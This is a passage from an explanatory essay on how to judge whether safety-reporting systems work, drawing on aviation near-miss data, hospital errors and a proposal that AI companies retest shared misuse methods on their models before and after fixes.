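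The drop in surgical errors at New York hospitals, mentioned earlier, is weak evidence too, partly because the figures do not include a comparison with hospitals that had no new rules.

It is especially hard to judge a reporting system by its effect on rare disasters. Suppose a type of accident happens once every five years on average, and a new reporting system halves the rate. Over the next ten years, the expected number of accidents falls from two to one. But even if the system had no effect, there would be a 41% chance of seeing no more than one accident in that time. A government that relied on counting disasters could wait decades to learn whether the system worked.

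Researchers could get an answer sooner by measuring something that happens more often. At Washington, they could compare the number of encounters within 500 feet before and after the FAA closed the section of route. There were 5.6 a month before the closure, so a large fall would be obvious within a year. That fall would be good evidence that acting on the data had reduced the danger, though it would not show how many collisions the closure prevented.

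There is less evidence from systems that deal with deliberate attackers. Lockheed Martin's success against the third malicious email, described earlier, is a single case. The Washington encounters differ from misuse because the aircraft were not trying to avoid detection. A fall in blocked attempts after an AI company improves its filters is therefore harder to interpret than a fall in close encounters.

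AI companies can still run a more direct test than airlines can. When one company warns others about a misuse method, each can try it on its own models before and after making changes, using the same requests. If the method worked on three of five models before the changes and on none afterwards, the warning prompted useful repairs. If nobody ran the test, the companies would know only that they had sent and received a warning, which is roughly what United and the FAA knew in the autumn of 1974.
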